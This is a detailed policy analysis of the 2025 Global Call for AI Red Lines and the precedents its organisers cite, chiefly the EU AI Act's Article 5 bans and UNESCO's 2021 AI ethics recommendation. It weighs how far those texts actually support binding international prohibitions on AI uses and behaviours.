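# How campaigns for global AI red lines cite existing AI bans as precedent, and how governments responded

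## The 2025 call and its claim that AI red lines already exist

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) that its supporters consider unacceptable under any circumstances. Some proposed red lines bind people, such as a ban on governments scoring citizens by their conduct, while others apply to AI systems themselves, such as a ban on copying themselves to new machines without authorisation. No worldwide treaty contains a list of such prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, a group of civil society organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on a list by the end of 2026.

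The organisers' answer to diplomats who find the call too ambitious is that AI red lines already exist. They cite the European Union's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation, a Council of Europe treaty, promises by AI companies and a US–China statement on nuclear weapons. If they are right, a new agreement would extend something governments have begun. If the cited texts are narrower than the organisers claim, the campaign is asking for something new and has to argue for it on other grounds.

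### The call and its signatories

Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. By the end of July 2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines website put the totals at more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations.

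The call's signatories include the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Brando Benifei, who was co-rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, also signed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the signatory organisations, but the Chinese model developer Z.ai is. The form invites individuals and organisations to sign, and no government is listed, so the signatures of many former presidents and ministers are little evidence of any state's position.

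The text is about two hundred words long. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and the loss of human control, and ask for an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not specify any red lines, and the text deliberately does not mention extinction. CeSIA announced the call on the forum LessWrong, in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. When readers there complained about the omission, an organiser replied that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing.

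### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

In the FAQ accompanying the call, the organisers divide red lines into limits on AI uses and limits on AI behaviours. Campaigners illustrate the difference with surveillance in an article for the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. A use ban forbids people or organisations to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces. It binds the operator, and the system may still be capable of surveillance. A behaviour red line requires the system itself to refuse, for example when its owner tells it to track the neighbours.

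The two kinds of rule put the burden on different people. Courts and regulators can enforce a use ban much as they enforce other laws, by finding the person who broke it. For a behaviour red line, the campaigners envision something closer to reactor safety, where the developer would have to show before release that the system will stay within the limit. According to a World Economic Forum (2025) article published six months before the call, a behavioural red line would have to require much more than a simple output filter to improve safety engineering, including system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing.

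A capability limit is a rule against developing or releasing a system that can do a given dangerous thing, whether or not it ever does it. The Global Call's organisers have no separate heading for capability limits, and in the FAQ they explain "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which blurs the distinction between behaviour and capability. Several of their behaviour examples are capability limits. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyber agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Another would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. A model that could copy itself to another server, but never did, would break a capability limit but not a behaviour red line.

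This matters a great deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a capability limit can stop a developer from building or selling a product that has not yet harmed anyone. CeSIA acknowledges this drawback in its November 2025 research agenda, *AI Red Lines*. It recalls that OpenAI was afraid to publish its early language model GPT-2, and concludes that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

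### How the FAQ uses precedents

The call itself contains one general sentence on the subject: red lines "should build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". The press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines mentions past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning, neither of which concerns AI. Only the FAQ is more specific.

The organisers of the Global Call first cite precedents in brackets, beside their examples of possible red lines. Six of the examples are limits on uses. Beside the one on nuclear command, the organisers note that the US and China have already agreed the principle, and beside the one on social scoring and mass surveillance, that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted it. The other four, on autonomous weapons, impersonation, children's safety and mass persuasion, have no such note. Another four examples are limits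 on behaviours. For self-replication, the organisers cite a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, and for the duty to build systems that humans can switch off, a set of civil society guidelines. For weapons of mass destruction, they cite the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which bind states but were not written about AI. The only AI-specific agreements between states that they cite therefore concern uses. Their AI-specific precedents for behaviours come from scientists, civil society and, in a paragraph below the list, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

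Two longer answers carry most of the argument. To the question whether international AI red lines are "even possible", the organisers reply mainly with agreements on other matters:

- the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1970)
- the Biological Weapons Convention (1975)
- the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer (1987)
- the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997)
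- the Mine Ban Treaty (1997)
- the UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005)
- the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017)
- the High Seas Treaty (2025)

A shorter passage on AI then covers the international AI summits, the Council of Europe convention, the US–China nuclear statement and Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions from a Pentagon contract.

In their other answer, to the question "Are we starting from scratch?", the organisers say "No" and cite nine texts, all about AI: the UNESCO recommendation of 2021, the Council of Europe convention, the EU AI Act, the US government's AI Action Plan, the US–China statement of 2024, the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, a statement that scientists issued in Beijing in 2024, the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, and the companies' internal safety frameworks. They describe only the AI Act as a binding ban on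 particular applications. They include the US plan because it calls for an "evaluation ecosystem, upon which we can set thresholds". An evaluation measures what a system can do but doesn't forbid anything, so the plan offers at most a tool that a future red line could use.

### What treaties on other technologies can prove

The list of treaties has grown since the launch. The answer, as CeSIA reproduced it on LessWrong in September 2025, named five agreements, on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, ozone, cloning and the high seas, and had no passage on AI. The treaties on chemical weapons, mines and the prohibition of nuclear weapons were added later, along with the AI material.

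One addition to the FAQ, a sentence on the Chemical Weapons Convention, may be a response to criticism. A reader of the LessWrong post objected to the Biological Weapons Convention being presented as a success story. Quoting a blog post on the treaty's history, the reader pointed out that it had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme immediately after signing. An organiser replied that the campaign knew of the problem, which was why the call mentions verification and enforcement, and offered to see whether a caveat could be added to the FAQ. In the July 2026 version, the organisers still write without a caveat that the nuclear and biological treaties prove "that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility". The new sentence follows this claim and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen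 the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

I think the organisers would grant the reader's point about what kind of success counts. The biological weapons treaty shows that hostile powers can sign a prohibition, but it is poor evidence that they will keep one. Chemical weapons are a much better example of a ban that works, but inspectors there had stockpiles to count and weigh. The campaigners are much less confident about AI. In the OECD.AI article, they say that the developers of today's large language models probably could not prove that their systems will not cross a given red line.

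The Global Call's organisers cite the mine and nuclear prohibition treaties as proof that medium-sized states and campaign groups can together bring about a binding treaty without the strongest military powers. That is true, and may encourage smaller states. Yet the call demands that "all advanced AI providers" answer to shared thresholds, and the leading providers are in the United States and China. A treaty without those two countries could still set a norm or restrict access to other markets, but it could not bind those providers at home.

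The eight agreements are also not all prohibitions of the kind the campaign wants. The cloning text is a General Assembly declaration, a form of soft law that does not legally bind the states that adopt it. The organisers describe the High Seas Treaty as a set of conservation regulations. The Montreal Protocol is closer, since it phased out whole classes of profitable chemicals, but CeSIA has not settled how closely it resembles the case of AI. *AI Red Lines* lists the conditions that made the protocol possible among the topics CeSIA would like someone to research.

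### Possibility, foundation and momentum

The word "precedent" does three jobs in this argument, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim that AI red lines already exist is sometimes used to show that states can agree to ban some AI. In its simplest form, this argument needs only one example, such as the EU AI Act, which 27 countries apply. Sceptical diplomats probably accept that much, but they may doubt that rival powers that are home to frontier developers would give up something at least one of them wants. To persuade them, the campaign would need a ban that both the United States and China had accepted, that required both to give something up, and that gave each some way to check on the other. An agreement not to do something neither country had ever planned to do would be much weaker evidence.

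In the Global Call's FAQ, the organisers write that they want to "build upon the principles and precedents" of earlier efforts. They mean that negotiators could use the existing texts as a foundation and extend them to new dangers, which is a stronger claim than that red lines are possible. A landmine treaty cannot be extended to AI, however encouraging its history, so only the AI texts can support this claim. Evidence for it would be definitions that fit frontier models, a procedure for adding prohibitions, a body that supervises compliance, and membership that includes the countries where the developers are. A text could lack all of these and still be a good ban on social scoring.

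In the OECD.AI article, the campaigners review the EU, UNESCO, Council of Europe and Seoul texts, along with American state laws, a Brazilian bill and Chinese rules. They call these efforts fragmented, mostly national or regional, often voluntary, and not always backed by clear definitions or robust enforcement. They add that few "fully anticipate the emerging risks posed by the most advanced AI systems". The campaigners still count the existing bans as bans, but concede that most do not cover the systems that worry them most.

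The organisers write in the FAQ that red lines "already exist and are gaining momentum", and the OECD.AI article concludes that the only remaining question is how fast this momentum can turn into enforceable standards. This claim is a forecast, and no list of dated texts can establish it. Supporting evidence would include governments adopting new bans, widening old ones, or moving from voluntary promises to law, and it would have to be weighed against delays, exemptions and repeals. The best evidence would be a government that adopted a new limit and gave an earlier one as its reason.

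### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument is older than the 2025 call, and some of the precedents the organisers cite are themselves earlier calls. The oldest is the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations supported, though no state was party to them. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, describe the guidelines as one of their own group's earlier initiatives. The guidelines prohibit secret profiling and social scoring, and they require the termination of systems that are no longer under human control. They are thus an early example of a document that combines use bans with something close to a behaviour red line.

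The Beijing statement came out of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in March 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Bengio, Yao and Hinton were among those who called for red lines in AI development. The scientists pointed to how rivals had coordinated during the Cold War, and their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also proposed first steps towards enforcement. States would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, national regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and countries would have to meet those requirements to access the world market.

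All three scientists later signed the Global Call, as did Marc Rotenberg, FAR.AI and the Beijing Academy of AI, which had been involved in hosting the Beijing meeting. The organisers are therefore partly citing their own signatories when they list the guidelines and the Beijing statement under "Scientific Consensus". The texts show that the demand has been consistent over the years and that Chinese and American scientists share it, but they don't show that any government has accepted it.

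Randolph and Rotenberg, both of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, were the first in this line to centre their case on existing AI bans. Writing in September 2024 for American lawmakers about to return from recess, they cited the UNESCO recommendation, the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, as the FAQ does now. They took their comparisons with other fields from consumer protection rather than arms control, citing the US ban on lawn darts in 1988, after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration's ban on powdered medical gloves. I find these in some ways the closer analogy for a capability limit, since regulators took products off the market because of what they could do to people. They are less useful to an international campaign because a single country's regulators imposed them, with no rival country to persuade.

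They also relied on US policy at the time, above all President Biden's executive order on AI and the guidance that told federal agencies to stop using systems that failed minimum safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For the US, the Global Call's organisers now list the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, citing its support for evaluations. Over two years, the US example has changed from instructions to stop using some systems to plans for testing them, which fits poorly with the claim of momentum.

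Randolph and Rotenberg described the Council of Europe treaty more carefully than the later campaign did. They wrote that it urges countries to consider the need for moratoriums or bans, whereas the OECD.AI article states that it "includes a moratorium".

In 2025 The Future Society turned the argument into a three-part series, listed on its page *International AI Governance*. The first part explains what red lines are. The second examines whether AI red lines already exist in practice, with examples from multilateral bodies and from regional and national governments. The third covers how governments could establish them globally. The call followed, and two months later CeSIA explained the purpose of the precedents in *AI Red Lines*: it is "essential to demonstrate to diplomats that we are not starting from scratch". The agenda proposes to strengthen the case by collecting what states have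 said at the UN and the OECD. It also proposes to merge the companies' thresholds until one can claim that all major developers already support some minimum red line.

Other campaigns have less need to cite existing bans as precedent. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, asks in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. That sentence mentions neither AI bans nor weapons treaties. Human rights organisations mostly want bans on particular uses of AI for their own sake. Article 19 (2024), which campaigns for freedom of expression, found that such bans are usually justified on the grounds that the technology is inaccurate, that it poses risks to human rights that nobody can mitigate, or that it widens the gap in power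 between institutions and the people they watch. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Global Partners Digital, also called for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that threaten human rights, in the week before governments met in Geneva for the first full UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An existing ban on face recognition directly supports a campaign to stop its use in the street, whereas CeSIA and its partners need the same ban to support limits on AI systems that copy themselves.

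## The EU AI Act's banned practices

The EU AI Act is the only one of the nine AI texts in the Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ's answer on starting from scratch that lets an authority fine a company for a prohibited use. The organisers write there that the EU has "strictly banned" applications the Act classes as an unacceptable risk. Their OECD.AI article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, says that the Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice together ban subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring and some kinds of biometric surveillance.

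The code is a poor addition. It is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose models show that they meet duties under the Act other than the bans. The bans are all in Article 5 and would stand without the code.

The Act's bans are real law. No earlier law anywhere contained such bans, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The word "strictly" is harder to defend, because almost every ban has a condition that narrows it.

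### The original eight bans

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The table uses the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Banned practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | They must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
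| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The same tests of distortion and significant harm |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to unfavourable treatment of certain kinds |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases by scraping images | Only untargeted scraping, from the internet or CCTV |
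| Inferring people's emotions | Only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets remains legal, as does some categorisation by law enforcement |
| Live remote biometric identification in public places by law enforcement | Three exceptions, with safeguards |

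The ban on live identification applies only to use, so companies may still sell the software. The other seven bans also prohibit placing the systems they cover on the EU market or putting them into service, so they bind sellers as well as users.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5 bans specific practices and leaves the underlying technology legal. For example, a call centre may not use software to infer how its employees feel. Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software on callers, although other laws might.

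The bans also apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that companies should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act but not from the bans in Article 5. Frontier developers who sell in the EU, including those based in the United States or China, therefore have to obey the bans.

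### What an authority has to prove about social scoring

Social scoring is the campaigners' favourite example of a use that governments already reject. In the FAQ, the organisers propose to prohibit it without conditions. The EU ban is much more specific, and an authority that wanted to fine someone under it would have to establish all of the following:

1. An AI system is involved. Under the Act's definition, it must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A clerk adding up points by hand is not using one.
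2. Someone has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
3. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a certain period of time.
4. It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
5. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
6. That treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

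Suppose a town's housing office trains a model on two years of parking fines, social media posts and complaints from neighbours, and moves applicants with low scores to the bottom of the waiting list. The first five elements are easy to show. The sixth is also met because the parking fines and posts come from contexts unrelated to housing, so the office is breaking the law.

If the office instead scores applicants only on whether they damaged their previous council flats, the data come from the same context as the decision, and the authority has to show that the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. Excluding someone for ten years over one broken window would probably meet that test, but giving someone a lower place in the queue after repeated serious damage probably wouldn't. Reasonable officials could disagree about most cases in between. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur,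 accordingly writes in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

The EU ban applies whenever all its elements are present, but one of them is a judgement about proportion. This fits poorly with the idea of a red line that holds under any circumstances. A system that does not meet every element may still fall into the Act's high-risk tier, where it is legal but subject to extra duties. The Future of Privacy Forum gives credit scoring as an example.

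In another respect, the ban is wider than the campaigners suggest. The OECD.AI article refers to "public social scoring", but the ban's wording does not limit it to public authorities, so it also applies to private landlords and insurers.

The detail could still help negotiators. In the OECD.AI article, the campaigners recommend defining a red line by two boundaries, one for clearly acceptable conduct and one for clearly unacceptable conduct, and then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The social scoring ban has roughly that structure, but regulators and courts have yet to narrow its grey area.

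### Live face recognition by the police

The ban on live biometric identification comes closest to the FAQ's example of mass surveillance. It applies only when a system identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. It doesn't cover police who run the same software on yesterday's footage, or a shop that scans its customers, although data protection law still applies.

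Even when all the conditions are met, the police may use such a system where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat
- finding a suspect in a serious crime, from a list annexed to the Act, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

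Police may use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows some or all of them and sets out the rules. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. They may look only for the person they are targeting. In an emergency they can begin without permission but must request it within 24 hours, and if permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. No one may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a match.

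The ban works more like a licensing system in countries that have passed such a law, but it is close to absolute for the police in countries that have not. Countries may also adopt stricter rules.

### Exclusions and the objection from rights groups

The Act, including the bans in Article 5, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor does the work. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a company that offers face recognition to both police and intelligence services has to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Commission's guidelines.

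The Act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, and all research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The boundary is unclear because the Commission, in the guidelines, counts in-house development as a way of putting a system into service, which would bring it under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this hard to reconcile with the exclusion for research.

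These exclusions cover several of the FAQ's examples of red lines. Nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons are military uses, so the EU could not ban them by amending Article 5. A model that copied itself during a developer's internal tests would normally fall under the exclusion for development, although developers would most want to discover the problem at that stage.

Rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Amnesty International campaigned for a complete ban on live face recognition in public, and they object that the exceptions undermine the bans. To find one suspect, the police have to scan the face of everyone who walks past, and the cameras stay in place after the search ends. The groups also object that the ban on emotion recognition leaves out police and border guards, whose conclusions can harm a person more than a manager's can. When negotiators settled the text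 in December 2023, Amnesty warned that failing to ban public mass surveillance would set a precedent for the rest of the world.

Defenders of the Act can answer that the police may use live identification only if their national parliament has passed a law permitting it and a judge or an independent authority approves each use. The police must also notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, and those authorities and the Commission must report on the practice every year. Defenders can also argue that the Act would probably not have passed without exceptions, since governments insisted on them even though the European Parliament had voted for a complete ban.

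That answer is fair for policing, where the Act sets out safeguards. It does not apply to national security, where the Act requires neither a judge's approval nor an annual report, because the EU states agreed to bans that exclude their own armed forces and intelligence services. This gap is more worrying for the Global Call, since the governments it most needs to persuade regard advanced AI partly as a security matter.

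### Fines, authorities and the missing cases

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million, according to the law firm CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure*.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for EU institutions. Enforcement could begin on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect. Many countries have divided the work among several authorities. Under a draft law that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would police banned practices in the financial services it regulates, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, and the media regulator and the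 data protection authority would each enforce other parts of the bans.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, further centralises enforcement against the largest developers. It puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors. OpenAI's ChatGPT would be an example. The office is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to a system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. When a national authority suspects one of these companies of a breach and asks for an assessment, the office has four months to say whether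 it will act.

When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the first year of the bans in early 2026, no authority had announced a fine, an investigation or any other enforcement action under Article 5.

The lack of cases is limited evidence that the bans have failed. Authorities had held enforcement powers for only about six months, and some countries had not yet decided which authority would use them. Regulators had also acted against some of the same practices under data protection law, which gave them less reason to try out a new article. Some companies may have withdrawn products to avoid a fine, which would not have produced a case. The campaign can cite the Act as proof that governments will attach heavy penalties to a ban on AI uses, but it cannot yet point to a case in which those penalties stopped anyone.

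### The bans added in 2026

In July 2026 the EU extended the list with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

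The Commission's proposal of November 2025, which was meant to simplify the Act, did not include the new prohibition. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts that governments introduced it in their negotiating position of March 2026, while the Parliament put forward an equivalent. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The law was in force by 27 July, about four months after governments had settled their position.

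That is fast for EU legislation, and it helps the campaign in two ways. First, the Act already required regular reviews of Article 5, so a procedure for adding bans existed before anyone knew which ban would come next. Second, governments used that procedure to address a danger that had grown since 2024. The legislators justified the change by citing the widespread use of systems that generate such material, including "nudification" apps.

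The ban was also an easy case, because sexual abuse material involving children was already a crime in the EU and hardly anyone defends using AI to undress strangers. A ban on a capability that leading developers want to sell would meet far more resistance. The same amendment gave companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the existing prohibitions stayed in force. Because the amendment both widened the list of bans and postponed other parts of the Act, it only partly supports the campaigners' claim of momentum.

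How the new bans work is more relevant to the campaign than what they cover. For users, they are ordinary use bans, which a person breaks only by setting out to make the forbidden material. They go further for providers, who may not release a system designed to produce such material. Providers also may not release a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. The legislators list training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse among the possible measures.

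Under this rule, a provider has to build a system that will refuse certain requests. That comes closer than any of the original eight bans to what the campaigners call a behaviour red line. It also gives the organisers a precedent for their example on children's safety. But the standard is lower than the proof they want from developers. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

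The legislators also chose not to limit what models are capable of, writing that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video and audio. A developer may build a model that could produce the forbidden material, as nearly any good image generator could, provided that its safeguards work.

### Similar bans outside the EU

In the OECD.AI article, the campaigners list prohibitions similar to those in Article 5, including laws in Texas, New York and California and a bill in Brazil, but they do not show that any of these lawmakers were following the EU. The campaign would have better evidence of momentum if other countries had copied Article 5.

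The closest match is in Texas, where the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026. It forbids government bodies to score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics where this leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. These two alternatives repeat the EU's almost word for word, and the drafters had almost certainly read Article 5. But the shared wording does not show why legislators voted for the Act, and its rule on social scoring does not apply to private companies.

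The other two American laws have little in common with the EU list. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of frontier models. Brazil's bill, which had not become law when the campaigners wrote, would ban social scoring and autonomous weapons. The EU Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

The EU bans have spread more clearly through trade. They apply to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply with the bans there, whether or not its own government agrees with Article 5. The EU's influence over these companies is not evidence that the US or Chinese government would sign a similar list of bans.

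### What 27 governments agreed to

The Act shows that 27 governments can agree on a binding list of banned AI uses, attach large fines to it and extend it two years later. But they had advantages that UN negotiators lack. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, a qualified majority of governments can, together with the Parliament, bind the rest, whereas no majority at the UN can make a state join a treaty. The EU also has a common court that makes the final ruling on what the law means.

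None of the bans limits a frontier capability, although the Act defines terms that could have been used to write such a limit. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and bases its definition of "systemic risk" on them. The legislators used these terms to impose extra duties on developers, but not in Article 5, which contains the bans. A company may therefore sell the most capable model in the world in the EU, as long as it meets those duties and avoids the banned practices.

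## The UNESCO recommendation and the Council of Europe convention

The EU's bans apply in 27 countries. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite a text from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, as evidence of worldwide agreement. Their FAQ says twice that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance, and the second time it adds that the text "explicitly calls for prohibiting" both. The figure of 193 is correct but does not include the United States, and the FAQ overstates what the text says.

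### One sentence in paragraph 26

UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, adopted its AI ethics recommendation on 23 November 2021. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs, and the campaign cites the last sentence of paragraph 26 as precedent: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

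The rest of the paragraph covers how to justify the choice of an AI method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, rest on sound science and suit its context, and its use "must not" violate human rights. The recommendation uses this stronger verb for a duty that states already had under human rights law, and the weaker "should not" for scoring and surveillance. The paragraph includes no call for governments to pass a ban.

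Paragraph 26 also doesn't define social scoring or mass surveillance. Under the EU AI Act, an authority has to establish a series of legal elements before it can call something social scoring. A government that accepted the UNESCO sentence can deny that its own programme counts, for example by describing a city's camera network as targeted policing. Paragraph 11 adds that the recommendation's principles may conflict, and that states may limit human rights where this has a lawful basis and is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Most governments that watch their citizens believe, or at least claim, that they meet those conditions.

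The UNESCO recommendation is soft law. The General Conference recommends in the opening clauses that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", by legislation or other means, in line with their constitutions.

UNESCO used the stronger description before the campaigners did. In its announcement, as it appears in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, UNESCO said that the recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, explained the ban to reporters by calling such technologies invasive. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, she did not name any country that used them. Randolph and Rotenberg likewise wrote in 2024 that the recommendation "explicitly prohibited" the two practices. The recommendation's actual wording, "should not be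 used", is perhaps close enough to a ban in ordinary speech, but a diplomat who has to defend it to a foreign ministry's lawyers would want the difference pointed out.

Two other passages might help the campaign, although the organisers don't cite them. Their FAQ gives no precedent for their example on autonomous weapons, but in paragraph 36 the member states agreed that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The FAQ also gives none for the example on human impersonation, but under paragraph 127, states should ensure that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with an AI system that imitates a human, and can refuse to. Both passages are as voluntary as paragraph 26, and "as a rule" allows exceptions, but citing them would add to the subjects on which the campaign can show some agreement among governments.

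### Which 193 states

UNESCO says in a later publication that the recommendation was adopted by acclamation, meaning that delegates approved the text together without a recorded vote. No government had to vote separately on the surveillance sentence or explain how it would comply. Acclamation still shows that no government objected strongly enough to insist on a vote. This has some significance because the members included China, Russia and all the EU countries.

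Fewer states helped negotiate the wording than approved it. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that about 300 participants from 102 member states attended the meetings of government-nominated experts in April and June 2021. The other 91 member states had nobody at these meetings, where the experts negotiated the text. UNESCO writes on its Dutch website that all 193 members agree on each word of a recommendation, but this is true only of the final approval.

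The same rapporteur's report lists the United States as an observer from a non-member state. The US and Israel had both left UNESCO at the end of 2018. Readers can easily miss the US absence because the UN also has 193 members, so "all 193" sounds like the whole UN. In 2021 UNESCO's members included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN member states, and did not include the United States, Israel or Liechtenstein, which are.

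The US, home to most of the leading frontier AI developers, was outside UNESCO when members adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023 under President Biden, and the recommendation has since applied to it on the same voluntary basis as to other members. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US would leave again at the end of December 2026, which is also the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement. The campaign's claim about "all 193 UNESCO member states" is literally true, but it does not show that the US government ever accepted a limit.

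### Reporting on the recommendation, and surveillance since 2021

UNESCO members have a firmer duty to report on a recommendation than to follow it, because the organisation's constitution obliges them to report what they have done about it. Yet the AI recommendation leaves states to monitor their own policies "according to their specific conditions, governing structures and constitutional provisions". A government could report on AI ethics courses for its civil servants and omit its surveillance cameras. UNESCO can help by developing methods, including ones for assessing a country's readiness for AI and a system's ethical impact. States "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. The monitoring chapter does not create a body that inspects surveillance systems, hears complaints from people under surveillance, or finds a state in breach.

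There seems to be no documented case of a government stopping or narrowing a mass surveillance programme and giving paragraph 26 as a reason. Such a case would be the best evidence that the recommendation limited mass surveillance. The EU later banned social scoring and most live face recognition by police, but the European Commission had proposed both bans in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text. If either document influenced the other, the EU's draft is more likely to have influenced UNESCO's.

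Some members have moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament voted to let the police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, in a law aimed at Budapest Pride. Chinese authorities still run one of the world's most extensive public camera systems. Neither government renounced the recommendation, which is not legally binding.

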